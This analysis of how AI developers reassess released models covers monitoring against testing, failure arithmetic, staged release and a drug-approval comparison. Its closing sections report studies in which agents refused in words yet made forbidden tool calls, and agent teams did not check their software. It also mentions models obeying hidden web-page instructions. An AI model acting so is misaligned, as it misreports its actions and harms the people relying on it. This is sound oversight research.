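| | Anthropic, voluntary policy | OpenAI, voluntary policy | OpenAI, compliance document | Google DeepMind, voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected after release | Bug bounties, threat intelligence | Usage monitoring and user reports, as possible safeguards | Automated monitoring, user feedback, press and regulators, investigations | "Post-market monitoring", including incidents |
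| Other companies' integrations | Review of major contracts | Not mentioned | Names only integrations into OpenAI's own systems | Tests should reflect systems others will probably build |
| Time | Report on all public models every 3–6 months | No fixed interval for a released model | Six-monthly decision on updating, with exceptions | Periodic only for models past a threshold for stealth |
| Capability gain | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable model | Any update that might reach a new threshold | Material change through further training | Material increase in a later version |
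| New tools | No trigger | Significant new features that make earlier reports inapplicable | Integrations that materially increase risk | No separate trigger |
| Incidents | No trigger | Evidence that safeguards are failing | Serious incident | May lead to an update |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice | Irish subsidiary's board oversees | An unnamed "governance function" |
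| What may follow | Changed safeguards, disclosed in the next report | Review of safeguards, new deployment conditions | Updated Model Report, more safeguards | Updated risk assessment and safeguards |

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on every model it offers to the public, even those that haven't changed. This goes further than the Code's six-monthly update, which covers only a provider's most capable models. For each model, Anthropic will set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, although it expects to treat similar models together.

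An earlier version of the policy, in effect from October 2024, called for Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent evaluations were taking time its teams could have spent on more thorough ones and on improving their methods. Any provider that monitors continuously will face the same tradeoff, since with a fixed number of evaluators, more frequent checks leave less time for each one.

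Google DeepMind fully tests a new model before its first general release. When it later finishes another round of training on the same model, it checks whether performance has risen enough to cast doubt on the original judgement, and repeats the full tests if so. This is a sensible way to catch improvements in the model, but it won't trigger new tests when customers give an unchanged model passwords and a browser.

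Google DeepMind and OpenAI, however, deal with downstream integrations mainly by anticipating them in their tests. Google DeepMind's first round of tests should cover some of these integrations, because evaluators try to give the model suitable scaffolds and computing power to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". OpenAI also uses the best scaffolds available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

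### How OpenAI's wording differs from the Code's

Under the Code, a material change in a model's use or integrations is one ground for updating its Model Report. OpenAI's compliance document gives the example of a model whose "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Adding a browser to ChatGPT would count if it materially increased risk, but adding one to another company's legal product would count only if OpenAI read "use" broadly, because that product isn't one of OpenAI's systems.

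The Code and OpenAI's policy also differ on when a developer can skip the six-monthly update because a model hasn't changed. The Code requires the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances all to be unchanged, whereas OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities. If the model gained access to a new tool but was no more capable in itself, OpenAI could skip the update under its own wording but not under the Code's.

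OpenAI's duties as a signatory come from the Code, so these differences don't reduce them. The triggers are only examples, and the full framework may be more specific than the public summary. But downstream providers and researchers can read only the summary, and those who rely on it would reasonably conclude that OpenAI reassesses its models mainly for its own products.

OpenAI's voluntary policy has a better trigger for new tools. OpenAI applies the policy again to an existing model after a significant change in deployment conditions, such as allowing customers to fine-tune the model, publishing its weights or adding significant new features. Fine-tuning matters a good deal for downstream products, and OpenAI would assess this change before customers could use it. The trigger does not cover what each customer then does with fine-tuning.

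Little of this applies when a customer makes the change, as with the legal-research product and its unsupervised browser. If the model were Anthropic's, the next Risk Report would cover it within six months, but the voluntary policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, the most obvious systemic risk from the browser. If the model were Google DeepMind's, the company would have no new version to check and would reassess only if it noticed the product through its monitoring. If the model were OpenAI's, whether the policy applied would depend on what "use" means. The Code may require all three companies to act once they know about the product, but none has published a trigger that it clearly meets.

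One of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for misaligned AI, depends on how people use a model. It covers systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. A model could cross it without further training if a government ministry connected it to more systems. Anthropic can see how its own staff use Claude, but to learn how a ministry uses it, Anthropic would probably have to rely on the contract or on what officials chose to tell it.

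### Who decides, and what can follow

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any decision based on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

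Under OpenAI's voluntary policy, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, so its board oversees systemic risk there.

Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An outsider with worrying evidence about a released model therefore cannot tell who would decide whether to reopen the assessment.

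None of the four documents commits its company to withdrawing a released model if a reassessment goes badly. The Code is firmer, requiring signatories to act if they find the risks unacceptable. Anthropic's policy used to be firmer too. Its first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that general commitment and kept narrower ones, which depend on what competitors are doing.

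Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic argues in the policy that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement of the rewrite that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Regular Risk Reports serve that purpose, but they require Anthropic to explain its decisions where the earlier policy committed it to a fixed consequence.

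### Reassessment without an incident

Anthropic reassesses its models in Risk Reports, which don't need an incident to trigger them. It published the first in February 2026. Anthropic has to discuss whether it believes each public model has crossed a threshold, so any change of mind about a model already in use should appear in a Risk Report. It must also disclose noteworthy changes to safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones.

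In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this conclusion was based on a few days of internal evaluations, which had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, and on experts' assessments. In OpenAI's voluntary policy, the critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

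OpenAI learned this before any customer had built on Astra, which supports testing before release, at least for capabilities that show up in a laboratory. The case does not show how readily a company would raise the rating of a model that thousands of products already use, when new restrictions could break those products and cost the company revenue.

### Where companies already accept monitoring in place of tests

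In its compliance document, OpenAI argues that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures like post-deployment monitoring "rather than model evaluations before deployment". It describes its approach to assessing these risks as exploratory.

There is a reasonable case for relying mainly on monitoring to guard against manipulation. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of individually harmless posts, so a test of single answers could miss it, while a pattern across many accounts might reveal it. But OpenAI can only look for patterns in activity it can observe, and a campaign run through several downstream products may be hard to piece together. OpenAI can use monitoring as its main safeguard, but under the Code it still has to assess the risk of manipulation and judge it acceptable before release.

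The other exceptions limit who gets access. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. In its 2024 policy revision, Anthropic still required models with its stronger safeguards to pass intensive red-teaming (tests in which people attack the safeguards) before general release, but it would accept access controls and monitoring instead for sufficiently trusted users. OpenAI's voluntary policy lists gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse, as one possible safeguard.

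In a small trial, the model provider knows who has the model and can quickly withdraw it. Neither is true once a downstream provider has put the model into a product with a million users, most of whom the model provider cannot identify. These exceptions are therefore a better argument for staged release than for exempting ordinary commercial integrations from testing.

Evidence gathered after release can also justify weaker safeguards. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it may consider how often people have attempted a given kind of misuse, and safeguards need not be as strong if attempts appear rare. That is fair if the company would have noticed the attempts, but a low count would mean very little if most of them happened in products it cannot observe.

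OpenAI accepts that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Its voluntary policy tracks a danger only if the harm would be felt immediately or could not be remedied. For such dangers, a lack of past incidents offers little reassurance, and monitoring may detect the first incident too late to prevent harm.

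### How far California and New York hold companies to their words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and applies from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million.

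*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. These laws largely hold a company to its own policy, so the policy's exact wording matters. OpenAI writes that it "will" decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated Model Report, and an official could check that it did. It writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations in between, so it could run none without breaking its commitment. Only the Code requires these lighter evaluations.

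A company can also rewrite its framework. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, so the public would see if it weakened a promise, but it could still do so. Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports in its voluntary policy, which is separate from its compliance framework. The duty to follow a published framework may therefore not cover the reports, although a false statement in a report could still break California law. Anthropic has argued for similar federal rules, and wants them to explicitly prohibit developers from lying about complying with their frameworks.

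Critics doubt that the policies commit developers to much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as better organised than its predecessor, but notes that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The same problem affects monitoring, because a company can hardly fall short of its policy if it never states how much of its models' use it must be able to observe.

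GovAI welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has since allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any report. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain one only if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the third party does not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right.

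## What argument and arithmetic say about replacing tests with observation

The Code requires a provider to test a model before release and to monitor it afterwards. A provider that wanted to drop most of the tests would have to argue that monitoring can do their work. The argument needs four premises:

1. A model's integrations are too many and too varied to list in advance, so no provider can test them all.
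2. Real use is the most valid test, because nothing in it is a mock-up.
3. If an integration goes wrong, the provider will see it.
4. The provider can then correct the problem before it does much harm.

Even if a provider's tests are poor, it cannot replace them with post-market monitoring unless it can detect problems and correct them in time.

Stein and colleagues lean towards observation. They call pre-release information insufficient because risks arise from real use and depend on how systems interact with people and society. They want governments to gather much more evidence about deployed systems, but they do not propose that developers stop testing. OpenAI goes further for one risk, manipulation, preferring monitoring to pre-release evaluations. The Code leans towards testing, as do Rao, Keller and colleagues at NIST, who want monitoring to complement tests.

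The figures in the calculations below are illustrative. They show how the quantities affect one another and are not estimates for any real model.

### Why nobody can test every integration

Suppose downstream providers can include or leave out twelve features, such as a web browser, a document store, stored passwords and human approval. Each feature doubles the number of possible products, so twelve give 2¹², or 4,096, configurations. At 20 business days each, the period the Code calls appropriate for most evaluations, testing them all would take 81,920 business days, or about 328 years for one team working 250 days a year.

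The total is probably too high, because the 20 days include designing and debugging an evaluation, and a team can reuse much of that work for the next configuration. But the first premise is still true, because even at one day each, the 4,096 configurations would take 16 years to test. Real integrations also differ in their instructions, data and users, which are not simple on-off choices. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

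The argument is weaker than it seems, because a provider can learn a lot without testing every configuration. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of features, since many faults appear when just one or two features are present. For twelve features that can each be on or off, seven well-chosen configurations cover every on-off combination of any two, and testing them would take 140 evaluation days. Testing pairs could miss the danger in the legal-research example, which came from combining a browser, the lawyer's password and no approval at each step. But 24 configurations can cover every set of three features, which would take 480 evaluation days, or about a month for 24 teams working in parallel. That would be expensive, but a large developer could afford it, at least for its most capable models.

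Measure 2.2 of the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios for each systemic risk, so a provider can focus on the combinations that could do the most damage.

Monitoring has one clear advantage here because it can reveal which configurations exist. If customers have built only 60 of the 4,096, the provider can ignore the rest, and it could not have predicted which 60 they would build. But the provider still has to find those 60 and decide what would count as a failure in each. If it cannot foresee how an integration might fail, it will have nearly as much trouble writing a monitor for it as writing a test.

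### What a clean record can show

Suppose the provider runs 3,000 trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

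At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the provider would need 300 million trials without a failure. No laboratory will run that many realistic trials with a full product, but real use reaches that number in three days.

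The case for the second premise is therefore strong for rare failures. The rule of three also applies only if the trials are representative, with the same mix of products and requests as real use, and that mix doesn't exist before release.

But treating real use as a very large test has two problems. The first is that failures in real use can harm people, while failures in a laboratory don't. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the three days of real use would include 300,000 failures, each affecting someone. The second is that a use counts as a clean trial only if the provider would have noticed a failure in it. If a provider detects one failure in ten and sees none in three days, it can conclude only that there are probably fewer than ten failures a day, rather than fewer than one.

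Tests can also concentrate on dangerous cases, which ordinary use reaches slowly. Suppose one use in a million exposes the model to a web page with hidden instructions, and the model obeys them one time in a hundred. In 3,000 representative trials, the model would almost certainly never meet such a page. A tester could write 3,000 of them on a mock website and expect about 30 failures in an afternoon. In real use, at 100 million uses a day, the model would obey hidden instructions about once a day, and a provider that detects one failure in ten would need ten days on average to detect the first one. This advantage depends on the tester thinking of hidden instructions and on the model treating a mock page as it would a real one.

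### How many failures come before a response

A provider's chance of detecting a failure depends on its visibility, which is the share of the model's real use that the provider can observe, and on how often it recognises the failures it sees. Suppose the provider sees 20% of uses and recognises half of the failures in them. It then has a 10% chance of detecting any given failure (0.2 × 0.5), so on average ten failures will have happened by the time it detects one.

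That is an average, and bad luck can make it much worse. There is about a one in three chance that the first ten failures all pass unnoticed, and about a one in twenty chance that the first 28 do.

Detecting a failure does not stop the next one. The provider has to confirm the problem, find the cause, and change the model or persuade a customer to change the product. If failures happen five times a day and this takes 14 days, another 70 follow, for a total of about 80. In general, if *v* is visibility, *r* the share of visible failures that the provider recognises, *f* the number of failures a day and *T* the response time in days:

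expected failures = 1/(*v* × *r*) + *f* × *T*

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Failures by first detection | Failures during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 20% visibility, half recognised, five failures a day, 14-day response | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Visibility rises to 80% | 2.5 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Response takes 3 days | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Response takes 28 days | 10 | 140 | 150 |
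| Provider waits for three detections before acting | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| One failure a month | 10 | About 0.5 | About 10.5 |

When failures happen daily, responding faster helps far more than seeing more of them. Quadrupling the provider's visibility prevents fewer than eight failures, while cutting the response time to three days prevents 55. When failures happen once a month, visibility helps far more than speed, because almost all the failures happen before the provider first detects one, which takes ten months on average. Systemic risks are more likely to resemble the monthly failures, so visibility is the main constraint for them.

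A 14-day response is not especially slow, since a reassessment with 20 business days of evaluation takes 28 calendar days before anyone has analysed the results. A single detection may also look like a fluke, and a provider that waits for a pattern before acting will allow more failures. The Code's deadlines for serious incidents are shorter, but they are for reporting the incident to the AI Office, not for fixing the problem. Measure 9.3, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, normally allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. These periods begin only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

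The formula also favors monitoring because it treats every failure as equally likely to be visible. Real failures probably cluster in particular products. If a dangerous integration belongs to a customer whose traffic the provider cannot read, the chance of detecting its failures may be close to zero, however much the provider sees elsewhere. Evidence is needed to establish how much providers can see, how many problems go unreported and how long detection has taken in practice, and the answers could be better or worse than these figures.

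### When the first failure is the catastrophe

Eighty failures may be acceptable if each is a wrongly formatted citation in the legal-research product, which a lawyer can correct in a minute. Spending 480 evaluation days to prevent them would be excessive, and the delay would keep a useful product from people. For small, reversible harms, releasing the model and watching it is often the sensible choice, and companies have handled most software faults this way for decades.

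The case changes if each failure sends a client's confidential file to the other side, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The provider might still stop the problem after 80 cases, but all 80 disclosures would be permanent.

The formula shows why better monitoring isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even if the provider saw every use and recognised every failure, 1/(*v* × *r*) would be 1, its lowest possible value. Monitoring for failures cannot prevent the first one. If the first failure is a successful attack on a power grid, it hardly matters how quickly the provider detects it or how well it could prevent a second.

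In Zacherl's copy of the Code, Appendix 1.2.2 lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, including that it can materialise too fast for mitigations to keep up, that it can set off chain reactions, that its effects may be permanent, and that a small number of people or events may be enough to cause disproportionate harm. Each of these undermines the premise that a provider can correct problems in time. The chapter's recitals also give an important role to the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk, which is roughly the position of a provider that has not tested.

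Defenders of monitoring reasonably reply that warning signs often precede catastrophes. A model that eventually helps shut down a power grid may first be involved in many near misses, and a provider that notices one can act before the disaster. Stein and colleagues point out that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries.

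Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, in random order, and the provider detects one near miss in ten. The provider then has about a 91% chance of detecting a near miss before the catastrophe. But if five of these events occur each day and the response takes 14 days, the catastrophe has about an even chance of happening during the response. Overall, the provider would prevent it about 45% of the time, or about 78% of the time with a three-day response. That would be a valuable addition to other safeguards, but nobody would accept it as the only protection for a power grid. Some risks may also give no warning. For example, someone using a model to develop a weapon has a strong reason to hide early attempts.

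### Why nobody can recall released weights

All of this assumes that the provider can act on what it learns. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can add a filter, change the model, suspend a customer or switch off access altogether. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes notices that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had become unavailable, and that the company later restored access for a set of US organisations with the US government's approval. Anthropic also apologised to its customers for the disruption. A provider may hesitate to switch off a model partly because doing so disrupts every product that depends on it, including the ones that work well.

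A provider that has published its model's weights has given up most of these options. It can stop offering the download, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it, share it or remove its safeguards through further training. The provider can publish a corrected version, but malicious users will not install it. Measure 4.2 of the Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but a recall of published weights could only be a request. In the formula, *T* has no upper limit for copies that people keep using, so failures can keep accumulating.

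The copies are also harder to observe. Stein and colleagues note that collecting data at scale is difficult when the hosts are small and scattered. Post-market monitoring under the Code also ends when the provider stops offering the model, but the copies may remain in use for years.

Publishing weights can still be justified, because outside researchers can study an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one, and a small model may pose no systemic risk. But a provider that plans to publish the weights of a highly capable model cannot sensibly rely on watching first and correcting later. It has to test the model before releasing the weights, or at least run it on its own servers for a while first.

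### How staged release limits the damage

Staged release means giving access first to a few users and widening it as evidence comes in. Measure 5.1 of the Code lists it as an example of a safety mitigation. A provider might limit access to vetted users, expand it gradually based on post-market monitoring, or hold back the weights at first.

In the base case, the model fails five times a day at full release. If the provider begins with 1% of that use, and the early users are typical, the model fails about once every 20 days. Less than one further failure then happens on average during the 14-day response, compared with 70 at full release. But the provider still detects the problem only after ten failures on average, which takes about 200 days. Limiting exposure therefore protects people mainly by reducing the failures during the response. To reduce the failures before detection, the provider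 also has to watch the early users more closely. If it sees 80% of their use, it detects the problem after 2.5 failures on average, or about 50 days.

A quiet first stage can therefore be misleading. Even with 80% visibility, a 30-day stage has a slightly better than even chance of ending with no detected failures. A provider that then opened the model to everyone would still face five failures a day.

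Anthropic ran a restricted release of this kind, called Project Glasswing, in April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that the company gave its most capable model only to a consortium of technology companies. Amazon Web Services also offered the model, and its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an initial list of approved organisations, with priority for companies critical to the internet and for maintainers of open-source software. The aim was to let defenders find and fix weaknesses and share what they learned.

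In early June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (9to5Mac, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities, and reports that the move from restricted to public release took less than three months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5, a companion model with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners who already had the preview.

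For those months, the restriction limited exposure to organisations that Anthropic could name and contact. It is harder to say how far observation justified the public release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed to "swift progress" on stronger safeguards. This is a good reason to widen access, but in the Code's example the decision depends on the results of monitoring. Security teams looking for flaws in their own software are also not typical users, so months of their use would reveal little about how a language-learning app or a hiring assistant might fail.

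The case also shows why staged release needs some testing first. Anthropic restricted the model because it had already judged it too dangerous for general release. A provider that had done no testing would not know which models to restrict, who could safely have early access or what to watch for. The choice of early users also matters more than their number when one person can cause the catastrophe.

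### What medicines approved early can teach

For more than thirty years, medicine regulators have let companies sell some drugs before the evidence is complete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV crisis. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early measure, such as whether tumours shrink, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials to establish whether patients live longer or feel better. The EU and China have similar schemes called conditional approval.

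*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 US patients by 2022. Merck says accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

The later evidence has arrived more slowly and less reliably than the early access. The table combines three studies. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers all types of drug in the United States. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers cancer drugs approved early on the basis of trials with no comparison group. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) covers EU cancer drugs, with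 follow-up until March 2025.

| Early approvals | Converted to full approval | Still awaiting evidence | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all drugs, 1992–2025 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| US, 161 cancer approvals | 44.1% | 41.6% | 14.3% |
| China, 105 cancer approvals | 23.8% | 74.3% | 1.9% |
| EU, 26 cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | 38.5% | 53.8% | 7.7% |

China's low withdrawal rate is probably due to its scheme being newer and to many companies applying there only after confirming a drug's benefits elsewhere. In the US cancer group, 23 of the 94 approvals that had reached an outcome ended in withdrawal. Most of the withdrawn drugs had failed their confirmatory trials, and two were withdrawn over safety concerns. The 23 drugs had been on sale for an average of five years.

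Many studies were also late. A 2022 report by a US government inspector, cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Du and colleagues found 18 of 67 pending US cancer approvals past their deadline. More recent delays look shorter. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue US studies in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late. Delay can itself be a bad sign, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest.

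Early release also makes the later study harder. In a survey described by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, 55.8% of patients said they would probably join a trial if no treatment was available, but only 37.1% said so if a conditionally approved drug was already on sale. Starting the study before approval helps. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, cancer drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running, and 4.9 years if it began afterwards. A 2022 law lets the FDA require companies to have the trial under way when it grants approval. An AI provider could do something similar by agreeing with its large customers, before release, on what they will report and what it will measure.

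Regulators have struggled to remove products that people already rely on. Companies have contested withdrawal only three times, and those cases took 7, 11 and 30 months to resolve. After several patients died of liver failure following treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, the FDA demanded that the manufacturer stop shipping it. Parents of children with the disease campaigned to restore access, and the agency partly reversed its decision. A model provider that wanted to withdraw a model from thousands of working products could expect similar resistance, and unlike the FDA, it would also lose revenue.

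The comparison makes the case for replacing tests look stronger than it is, because accelerated approval does not replace them. All of these drugs went through trials in people before they went on sale. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed unanimously rejected a weaker scheme that would require evidence of safety but not of benefit. The early trials were small, though, and 148 of the 161 US cancer approvals rested on trials with 200 participants or fewer. Du and colleagues put the minimum for identifying a drug's common side effects at 300 patients. That fits the rule of three, by which seeing no cases of a side effect in 300 patients puts its rate below about 1 in 100.

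The follow-up is also more demanding than monitoring. A confirmatory trial has a stated question, a deadline and usually a comparison group, so it can show that the drug caused the result. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a provider gathers relevant information, which may never show whether a particular integration is safe.

Regulators accept the uncertainty because the patients are seriously ill and have few alternatives. Someone with advanced cancer may reasonably take a drug that might not work. Few AI products offer their users a comparable benefit, and the people at risk may not be users at all. For example, job applicants have not agreed to try an experimental hiring assistant, nor have people living near a power station agreed to a test of a model's hacking abilities. A drug also mostly harms the people who take it, one at a time, whereas a fault in a model can appear on the same day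 in every product that contains it.

In other ways AI providers are better placed than drug companies. They can collect evidence from millions of uses in a week, and they can change a hosted model without a recall. But they have less time to study each model. Half of US accelerated drug approvals converted to full approval, and those that did took a median of 3.2 years. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its successor in June, so by the time a study that long finished, hardly anyone would still be using the model.

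## Experiments on how well tests predict behaviour in real use

A provider that tests its model in a few mock-ups assumes that the results will hold in products it has not tested, and that thousands of trials can predict behaviour over billions of uses. The less these assumptions hold, the stronger the case for relying on monitoring after release. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions by running one model in different integrations, replaying old conversations with a new model, and extrapolating from small samples to large ones.

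### The same model in different integrations

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. The task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

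With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A second task involved a trade-off between views and accuracy in a news recommender, and the models ranked differently. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The two tasks' scores measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But a provider that tested teams only on the recommender would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

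The transcripts suggest why the sepsis teams did worse. Each programmer worked on one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished classifier on real data. As a result, they noticed fewer of the patients it missed, and they were also less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The same behaviours appeared in the recommender teams, but consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

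The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and give every agent a written safety specification. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. An earlier study of 12 tasks, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also found that teams served business goals better and ethical goals worse than individual agents. The direction of the effect therefore seems to carry over between tasks better than its size. However, Srinivasan's team tested only Anthropic's models and deliberately set conflicting goals, so its figures are not estimates for an ordinary product.

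Even the label "multi-agent" predicts little about how a scaffold will affect safety scores. One of Gringras's scaffolds also used two agents, one criticising the other's answer, and it barely changed the pooled safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support a decision about release.

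Adding tools can also change a model's behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including employment and law, and recorded whether the models tried to use them in forbidden ways. Across 17,420 results, all six models sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised.

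Cartagena and Teixeira compared a neutral version of those instructions with one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Across the three versions, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the model least affected by the wording and by 57 for the most affected. Most of the scenarios were deliberate attempts to get round the rules, so these rates would not apply to ordinary users. But downstream providers write their own instructions, and an engineer trying to make a product more helpful might add a sentence urging the model to use every available tool.

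Two other experiments also found that models behaved less safely when they used tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text failed to refuse harmful requests up to 68.7% more often, in relative terms, when they used tools. One possible reason is that the tools' output buries the original request. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found failures when models that had followed the rules in text alone were given tools. It also warns that evaluators who count only completed harm will miss models that repeatedly try forbidden actions and fail.

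Testing a few integrations can therefore reveal kinds of failure to look for elsewhere, such as an assembled system that nobody checks, but it is a poor way to estimate how often those failures will happen. The same nine-agent team performed very differently on two tasks, which weakens the case for covering a model's integrations with 24 well-chosen configurations. A provider would also have to vary the tasks and instructions.

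### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to avoid inventing test cases by reusing conversations that have already happened. It published an early version of this work, called production evaluations, in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the later method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove account identifiers and other identifying information.
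2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discarding the old model's reply.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to grade the replies for a fixed list of bad behaviours, and search them for new ones.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the two sets of rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. It also excluded the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The main results therefore don't cover the downstream products that a provider finds hardest to test.

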